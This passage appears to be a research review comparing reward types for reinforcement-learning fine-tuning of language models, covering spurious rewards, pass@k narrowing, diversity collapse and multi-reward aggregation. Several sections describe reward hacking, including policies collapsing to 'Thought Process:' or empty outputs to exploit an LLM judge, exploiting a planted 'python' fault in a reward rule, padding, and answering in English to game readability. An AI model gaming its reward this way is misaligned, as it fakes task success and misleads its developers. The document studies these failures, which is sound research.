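Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise correct reasoning even though it was trained on preferences. If so, the comparison on mathematics prompts was between two rewards for correctness, and it doesn't show that correctness needn't be rewarded. The study didn't test this explanation, which could be done by counting how often the reward model ranks right solutions above wrong ones on the training problems. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters produced similar MATH500 scores, so if the explanation is right, even small reward models can recognise correct reasoning well enough to improve mathematical skill.

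Another possibility is that much of the gain came from habits that almost any sensible reward would teach, such as answering a request and then stopping. A base model is trained only to continue text. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs reached the 4,096-token limit before fine-tuning, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a checker. Learning such habits would explain how mathematics training raised AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3% to 29.9% without any chat prompts, and why checkers added only 2 or 3 points for Llama, which could already respond to requests.

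The researchers argue that reasoning itself improved. They classed 26.6% of the untrained model's MATH500 answers as reasoning errors and 1.8% as format errors, and training reduced the share of reasoning errors to about 20%. But they counted an output as a reasoning error if it got stuck in a loop or just restated the problem, so a model that only learned to finish its answers would also appear to reason better.

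A run with random rewards would help separate these explanations. Without one, similar scores under every reward could mean either that the choice of reward matters little or that the reward contributed little to the gain. *BLEUBERI*, a 2025 project described below, cites earlier work in which random rewards improved math performance in some Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

Training also lasted only sixty updates. The models didn't use an extended thinking mode, and their training outputs were limited to 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because policies learn to exploit them over long runs. Sixty updates may be too few for that to happen, so a checker's main advantage might not have had time to appear.

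The finding that checkable skills don't depend on the scorer also covers only mathematics, science and code. Results differ for written constraints, such as a ban on commas. Adding a reward model to Pyatkin and colleagues' checker removed most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, and Bhaskar and colleagues' chat-trained models became worse on IFEval, a test of such constraints that Yin and colleagues did not use. A reward for general quality can help with mathematics because a good explanation probably has a better chance of reaching the right answer, but a good explanation can still break a rule against commas.

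*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives another example with constraint prompts. Adding an LLM judge's bonus to the checker's reward generally produced higher judged quality than the paper's own method, which used no judge. This is unsurprising, because the judge used the same instructions in training and in the quality test. But the paper's method did better on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B.

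### A program that scores open requests

None of the eight runs in the table pairs chat prompts with a checker, because an open request has no final answer to match. The experiment therefore can't show that chat gains *require* a reward model, although Yin and colleagues draw that conclusion. Perhaps any reward that depends on the whole answer would produce them.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, partly fill the gap with a program that compares an open answer with a stored one. The program computes BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

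$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference answer, and $w_n$ is the weight for sequences of length $n$. The brevity penalty BP is 1 for an output longer than the reference and shrinks as the output gets shorter. Padding also lowers the score, because extra words rarely match.

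BLEU is a crude measure of answer quality, but it matches people's preferences surprisingly often. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five reference answers picked the one users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on the same 5,000 prompts, most of them about writing. Llama received some supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The table shows scores averaged over four chat tests, all graded by an LLM judge.

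| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with the reward model for two of the three models, and slightly better for the third. Random rewards had little effect or made the models worse, so the gains didn't come just from running the training algorithm. For Llama, supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers worked best.

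Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second researcher may have slightly preferred the answers from the model trained with the reward model.

These results weaken the claim that better chat needs a reward model. A fixed program can produce much of the improvement if it scores the whole answer, the prompts are open-ended, and someone supplies good reference answers. The quality of the references matters a great deal because they must supply the preferences that a reward model would learn from its training pairs. When the references came from a weak model with half a billion parameters, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, less often than a rule that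 picks the longer answer.

The result also conflicts with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which word-matching rewards lowered GPT-4's ratings. Those experiments used different word-matching formulas (ROUGE-L and BERTScore), prompts and reference answers. Chang and colleagues report that BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU in their setup, so the formula alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Chang and colleagues also chose the prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, which left more room for improvement.

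### No complete comparison yet

No published study appears to compare likelihood rewards, rules, and judges or reward models in a single setup. The closest, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), compares a rule-based checker, an ordinary reward model and an LLM judge. The researchers first trained the judge to evaluate the policy's own outputs. It reasons about several answers together, and its comparisons become the reward.

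Aggarwal and colleagues report that this judge led to better policies than either alternative, on mathematics and physics and on open instructions. Some of their scientific questions have answers that are matrices, inequalities or piecewise functions, which rules mark badly. When a standard rule and a strong model disagreed about such an answer, the model was right in 94% of 168 cases. This may be why the scorer mattered more for them than for Yin and colleagues, whose mathematics problems had answers that a rule could match reliably.

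Each study therefore compared only two of the three families of reward. Lin and colleagues compared a likelihood with a judge, Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared likelihoods with a rule, and Yin and colleagues compared checkers with a reward model. Combining these results to compare all three families would be unsafe, because the likelihoods in the first two studies measure different things. In Lin and colleagues' speech experiment, Mistral's perplexity rewarded predictable output, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded reasoning that made a known answer probable. Nobody has yet compared that second reward with a judge on the same open requests.

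## Does the reward add ability or narrow the model to what it already does?

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores hardly depended on the scorer. That would make sense if the model could already solve most of the problems some of the time, and almost any reward made its good attempts more common. On this view, the starting model determines what fine-tuning can achieve, and the type of reward matters less. The opposing view is that rewarding success teaches a model skills it could never learn by becoming more confident in what it already does.

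Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "selection". Training can select outputs that the model already finds likely, or outputs that are correct. Both start from the model's own attempts, but only a reward for correctness adds outside information.

### Gains from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found surprising evidence that the starting model matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 updates and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

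| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Qwen, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. However, on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the weaker rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards, which leaves open why these rewards work on Qwen.

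Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen mathematics models' habit of writing Python code as part of their reasoning, although they can't run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, the share with code was about 90% or more, even with spurious rewards. Writing code more often can't explain the whole gain, though. If the accuracy of answers with code had stayed at 60.9%, a model that wrote code every time would score only 11.5 points higher than before training.

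### Clipping, memory or unused skill

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one step, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this asymmetry amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are noise.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their analysis, clipping makes outputs more predictable but gives no useful signal about which are better. They also found gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models. They explain that a model that is usually right produces few wrong outputs for random rewards to reinforce, so the noise harms it less. This could explain why a strong model isn't damaged much by random rewards, but it is less convincing as an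 explanation for a gain of 21 points.

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and often answered correctly without being given the full question. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised shortcuts in Qwen.

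Some of the gain also comes from prompt formatting. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models, before fine-tuning, scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement from fine-tuning only restored the score they got without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of papers in this area, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from a better prompt without any training.

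To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, beyond what they took to be its ceiling before this training. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

But memory can't be the full explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems, and some of their random-reward runs improved a great deal. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early in the next stage, when developers switch to selected, more task-focused data. Both versions learned from the same outputs and the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of learner and output source. When the later version had written the outputs, it gained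 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version 0.6. Within each comparison only the learning model varied, so the difference in gains must come from that model.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen behavior that the prompt brings out, such as writing steps before an answer.

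The best runs make this look more useful than it is, because the average gains were far smaller and finding the best runs requires correct answers to test against. The wide spread between runs also fits the instability that Wu and colleagues saw.

These experiments matter because many comparisons of rewards use Qwen2.5 models and MATH500, a combination on which even random rewards appear to help. A gain there is weak evidence for a reward unless the researchers have also tested a random one. Zhao and colleagues did this for self-certainty and found that random rewards made their model much worse.

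### More right answers, fewer solvable problems

The dispute over pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, concerns correct rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with rule-based rewards, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds, in mathematics, code and problems with images. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

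For example, suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to 0.5%.

| Attempts | Before: average pass@k | After: average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 53.9% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 63.7% |

Training doubles single-attempt accuracy, but the untrained model scores higher when both models get four or more attempts. Accuracy on B could fall even if wrong answers to B never earn a reward. With eight attempts per update, all eight fail on B about 66% of the time, and B then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from A, and an approach that suits A may displace the one that B needs.

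Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, since a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the base model's reasoning for 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve.

The researchers also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and none made much difference. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only a little, so less random sampling does not fully explain the lost solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

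*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. However, GSM8K is easy by current standards, so it gives a model little opportunity to learn something it couldn't do at all before training.

### Problems gained and problems lost

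Average pass@k could fall even if the model learned to solve new problems, as long as it lost more problems than it gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

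Their explanation starts with the formula for pass@k. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, a rough estimate of the success rate is $p = 1/8$. Then

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise pass@256 any further. It can also narrow the model's approach, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. Most updates in ordinary training are of this kind, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues expect pass@256 to fall even if the model is learning to solve some new problems.

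They then followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Chance would produce some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both difficult benchmarks. They gave every failure a reward of −1 and left out GRPO's comparison within the group, which would have given these updates no effect. With no correct solutions to reinforce, the updates could only make the sampled mistakes less likely. The freed probability presumably went to other approaches, some of which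 worked. Correctness rewards can therefore extend what a model finds within 256 attempts, though ordinary training mostly doesn't use them this way.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger increase. Over three rounds, they measured which problems were at the edge of each model's ability and chose the training problems accordingly. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But each round also included a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge. Though few, these solutions are a form of distillation, which is known to extend pass@k, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

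Longer training can also produce gains that short runs miss. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* restarted training for 2,000 more updates after an early plateau in which the model had mostly learned to format its answers. Accuracy under lenient marking of the format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

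Some of the evidence for narrowing is also thin. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without extending what it can do, citing a run in which Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

### Likely answers against correct ones

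If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour its own likely outputs, then training directly for likelihood should work as well as training for correctness. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by changing the objective while keeping the training procedure the same. Most of their objectives aim at a version of

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

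Here $r$ is the reward for a correct answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. An $\alpha$ above 1 sharpens the starting model's preferences, and without the reward, this sharpening is the formula's only effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula is the ordinary solution for maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

Sharpening helps only when the model's most likely output is right. In the pens example, the starting model gives the wrong answer, Warm, a probability of 0.7 and the right answer, Bare, 0.2. Sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ raises Warm to 0.993 and lowers Bare to 0.007, while the correctness reward with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ raises Bare to 0.65.

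Mittal and colleagues also trained on correctness alone and on likelihood alone, both without a KL penalty. The likelihood reward was the total log-probability that the starting model assigned to the policy's output. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on three hard sets of competition problems, including the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). Each pair gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
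|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
| Correctness | 40.9 / 66.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |
| Likelihood | 12.0 / 23.3 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 4.9 / 10.0 |
| Likelihood, best point in training | 35.4 / 60.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 13.6 / 30.0 |
| Mild sharpening ($\alpha = 1.25$) | 35.2 / 62.2 | 28.3 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 28.9 |

By the end of training, every score had improved with the correctness reward and fallen with the likelihood reward. The likelihood reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective, not the optimiser. Total log-probability favours short outputs, so the policy learned to write less and less. Under this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 38.2% to 1.9%. When the researchers fixed the length of training outputs, accuracy ended at 44.5%, still below the 50.6% that the correctness reward reached under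 the same condition.

The paper concludes that sharpening can't explain all the benefits of task rewards. The final scores support this, but the margin depends on the kind of sharpening. Mild sharpening was stable, and its single-attempt scores came within about 6 points of the correctness reward's on AIME 2024, 4 on AIME 2025 and 1 on HMMT. Without any further training, Qwen2.5-3B reached 69.2% on MATH500 using beam search, which looks for likely outputs, compared with 66.9% after training with the correctness reward. On the harder problems, beam search did no better than ordinary sampling, except for a half-point gain on AIME 2024.

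The pass@16 results are harder to interpret. Mild sharpening uses no information about which answers are right, yet it raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 16.6 points. A higher pass@16 therefore doesn't prove that the model gained new ability. The model may only be finding correct answers in 16 attempts that used to take it hundreds. Training also capped outputs at 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME problems, so every method may have gained partly by teaching the model to finish sooner.

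The results of *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. A correctness reward can pick out a right answer to which the model gave a low probability, which sharpening can't do, but the model might still have produced that answer within a few hundred attempts. In that case, the reward adds information about which attempt to trust, which is a large improvement for anyone who needs one good answer and can't check it.

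### Losing bad answers and losing good ones

Open-ended writing has no single correct answer, so pass@k doesn't apply directly, and researchers often measure entropy or how much a model's outputs differ. A fall in either can be good or bad. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely cover letters for one request, and four are good. Its entropy over whole letters is 3.3 bits. If training removes the six bad letters, entropy falls to 2 bits and every user gets a good letter. If the policy then settles on one of the four good letters, entropy falls to zero, and a user who asks for alternatives gets the same letter again.

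The kind of reward affects the second step. A checker that passes all four letters gives them the same reward, so the exact solution with a KL penalty keeps them in their original proportions. A reward model gives each a slightly different score. If the scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.75 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the solution gives the top letter a probability of 84% and the bottom one less than 1%, even though few readers would notice a difference in quality.

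In practice, training with a checker narrows the good answers too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe a cycle in which the policy samples its more probable correct solutions more often, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more probable. By the end of their runs, the share of training problems that the policy solved in at least seven of eight attempts had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%, so updates on those problems had few mistakes left to correct.

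Researchers were concerned about output variety before the recent work on reasoning. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning produced models that performed better on unfamiliar prompts, but their outputs were much less varied.

In more recent experiments, answers converged on certain habits. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues' reward training made Llama more likely to praise its own answer and to end by inviting another question. A reader might not mind either habit in a single answer, but together they make a model's answers more alike, whatever the request. The researchers' counts of these habits don't show how similar the answers were in content.

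Judges could also make different models more alike. *Checking the Checkers* cites an analysis in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the group amounted to only about two independent votes. Developers who train with different judges may therefore be rewarding many of the same preferences. This is an inference from the judges' behavior and needs to be tested directly on models trained with them.

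### When DPO makes good answers too likely

DPO has a similar problem because its loss allows the chosen output to become less probable. Some developers therefore add a term that keeps that output likely. *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) examines whether making chosen outputs more probable produces a better model.

One study trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two similar methods, then used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other language models. The models that gave chosen outputs the highest probability did not get the best ratings, and neither did those with the largest gap in probability between chosen and rejected outputs. In the 7-billion-parameter DPO runs, very large gaps coincided with worse ratings after about 1,000 updates.

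Models that gave chosen outputs a higher probability tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability tended to produce more varied outputs and get better ratings on new prompts. This makes sense if a factual question has one good answer and an open request has many. A reward model gave the ratings, so they don't show whether people would also have preferred the more varied models.

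A model's output can also become too varied, and Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs. One is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely next tokens, so sampling picks unlikely words more often. The other is a fall in entropy among those ten tokens after a rise. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the probability of the chosen output's token drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 and returns to 0.47. The model is as predictable as it was at the start but now favours the other token, so a good model and a bad one can have the same entropy.

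### One output for every prompt

In the most extreme narrowing, a policy gives the same output to every prompt. *Checking the Checkers* collects several cases and finds that the cause is usually a scoring error that the policy can learn to trigger. One LLM judge tended to accept outputs that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. After the policy was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

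Reward models and rule-based rewards can also fail. Training a small model with a reward model that scores reasoning steps lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. In a controlled arithmetic test, researchers changed the reward rule so that it also accepted any output containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the original rule. When this error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

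The comparison favours checkers in one respect, because the researchers had to plant the fault in the arithmetic rule, while the judges' weaknesses were already there. But Rombach and colleagues' program had no planted fault, and it also led a model to draw nearly the same flowchart for every description. A fixed program keeps outputs varied only if the easiest way to get a high score depends on the prompt.

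### Skills outside the training set

Training with an inaccurate reward can also make a model lose skills that the training prompts don't require. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training Llama 3.2 3B with a rule-based reward that made errors lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

Training with an accurate reward can also lower a model's score on some tests. After Wen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its MMLU-Pro score fell about as much with the correctness reward as with the two confidence rewards. The drop therefore probably came more from training only on mathematics than from the choice of reward. However, General-Reasoner's mathematics-only training raised MMLU-Pro scores, so narrow prompts don't always cause a loss.

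The reward seems to matter more for following written constraints, such as avoiding commas or staying under a word limit. Bhaskar and colleagues' models became much worse at this, while Dash and colleagues' checklist judge improved another model, though the training prompts also differed. A model that scores lower may still be able to follow the constraints but rarely do so, because nothing in training rewarded it. Testing it with many attempts per prompt would help show whether it has lost the skill or just uses it less often. If it succeeds within 64 attempts, the skill has become less likely, but if it never succeeds, the skill may be gone.

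## Can the side effects be removed without losing the gains?

None of the side effects is unique to one kind of reward. Confidence rewards produced the worst loops, but only with some formulas. Padding appeared with reward models, rubrics and average log-probability, while training with one LLM judge made a model write too little. Checkers, reward models and confidence rewards all narrowed the range of a model's answers. Because these side effects depend so much on how a trainer computes the score, computing it better might avoid them and keep the gains.

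The usual precaution, a KL penalty, doesn't change how answers are scored. If a scorer gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, a stronger penalty limits how much longer the model's answers become but doesn't remove the bias from the scores. The penalty would also limit improvements in clarity just as much if the scorer favored clear answers to the same degree.

### When one reward drowns out another

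Many remedies add a second score, and the result depends on how the trainer combines the two. The table uses the rule and the judge from the pens example. The last two columns show the GRPO advantages when the trainer adds the scores directly and when it first rescales each score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Output | Rule | Judge | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Rescaled, then added |
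|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare (£8) | 1 | 4 | 5 | +0.12 | +1.30 |
| Warm (£6) | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.16 | +0.57 |
| Loop | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.28 | −1.87 |

Warm ranks first when the judge's and the rule's marks are added, even though its price is wrong, because the judge's marks differ by up to seven points and the rule's by only one. Rescaling the marks before adding them puts Bare first.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Rescaling the rewards to equal standard deviations before summing them makes both correlations 0.71.

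The test task was translation from English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, and plain GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. An LLM judge preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. With rescaled rewards, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time, but readability rose only to 0.69, so rescaling lost nearly all of the readability gain. For a Qwen model, the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time even though neither reward had changed by more than 0.01, so the two scores don't explain the judge's preference.

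In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rescale rewards in the same way, then rescale the total across the whole batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for plain GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. When they only removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

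Rescaling doesn't settle how much each reward should count. In the pens example, doubling the judge's weight puts Warm back in front, at 1.85 against 1.18. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise objects that a rescaled sum still weights the rewards implicitly and lets conflicting ones interfere. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines a primary and a secondary reward under a stricter rule, so that the secondary reward can never lift an output the primary reward disfavours above one it favours.

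### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A reward for short answers is the obvious cure for excessive length, but a short wrong answer is much easier to write than a short right one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under this scheme, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long right one. In a second version, only correct answers could earn the length point, so a short wrong answer earned 0, a long right one 1 and a short right one 2. These are the results on AIME:

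| Length point | Training method | Accuracy (%) | Outputs over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Short and correct | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Short and correct | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The condition removed the loss of accuracy but led to somewhat more long outputs. The 2.3-point gain over the starting model is less than one AIME problem, so it is safest to conclude only that accuracy did not fall. On the easier MATH problems, the share of long outputs dropped from 26.0% to 1.4% and accuracy stayed level.

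Changing the reward weights worked less well. Reducing the weight of the unconditional length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often outputs exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model learned the easier task first almost regardless of the weights. Rombach and colleagues similarly found that giving more weight to a quality of their flowcharts often failed to improve it.

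Conditions like this one make rewards rise and fall together, so adding them counts their overlap twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) removes the overlap before applying the weights. With three rewards for tool calling, the method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average, but its accuracy on new examples was slightly lower.

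The correction can even turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights $a > b$, this happens when their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were correlated at about 0.98, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Some double counting is probably the smaller problem.

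### Giving the judge something to check

Judges reward padding partly because they can't easily see whether the extra text is right. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, combined an LLM judge with more objective scores to train a model that answers spoken requests. Their reward is

$$R = 0.35\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{check}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{same}} + 0.10\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

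Liu and Liu combine four reward terms, whose starting weights they then tuned. The first uses a judge to compare the answer with a stronger model's, after correcting for length. The second is a check, which they call a verifier, that uses answer matching or rules where the task allows it. The third rewards answers that keep the same meaning when a different voice asks the question, or when the recording is noisy or full of hesitations. The fourth rewards concise reasoning, but only when it makes the answer more accurate.

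To test the reward itself, three annotators compared pairs of answers to 1,000 requests that were not in the training data.

| Reward | Correlation with experts | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Judge with length control | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Judge with verifier | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Judge with consistency across recordings | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Full mixture | 0.71 | 0.08 |

Liu and Liu don't define length bias. It is most likely the correlation between reward and answer length, so zero would mean that longer answers have no advantage. They also don't say whether the judge with a verifier keeps the length control. Its low bias suggests that it does. If so, the verifier accounts for half of the rise from 0.56 to 0.66.

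A reward that agrees with experts on a fixed set of answers may still fail in training, because the policy can learn to produce answers on which the reward and the experts disagree. The training results are encouraging, though, since leaving out the verifier lowered the win rate on spoken instructions from 76.2% to 72.4% and accuracy on a speech reasoning test from 62.8% to 56.6%. No run left out the length control alone, so its effect on the trained model's answers is unknown. The paper also reports two different win rates for one of its baselines, 69.7% and 63.0%, on what appears to be the same test, so small differences may not be reliable.

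Most chat requests have no answer to check. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, get around this by turning preferences into a checklist:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads a prompt and two answers, is told which one the data prefer, and reasons about why that answer is better.
2. It extracts general rules from its reasoning, such as avoiding redundancy or keeping to the context provided. Wang and Xiong repeated this for 256 preference pairs.
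3. It merges duplicate rules, which leaves 1% to 2% of the original list.
4. During training, a smaller language model decides whether each output satisfies each rule. The trainer adds the share of satisfied rules to a reward model's score.

A model checks each output against the rules, so despite its name the method is closer to a judge with a rubric than to a rule-based reward. When the researchers repeated the checks 100 times with random sampling, about 83% of the verdicts on a typical rule agreed. The main drawback is that the method needs a separate judge call for every rule and output.

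Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.1% after training with the reward model alone, 16.8% with settings chosen to limit length, and 21.6% with AutoRule. AutoRule's effect on over-optimization appeared when training continued for a second pass through the data. On prompts like those in training, the ordinary GRPO model began to decline after step 52, while the AutoRule model held steady.

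The length-limited model also held steady. It used the same reward model with a stronger KL penalty, a lower learning rate and less random sampling, so more conservative training settings alone were enough to keep it steady on familiar prompts. AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of it on AlpacaEval, but each check used only 128 prompts, so the lead is about six answers.

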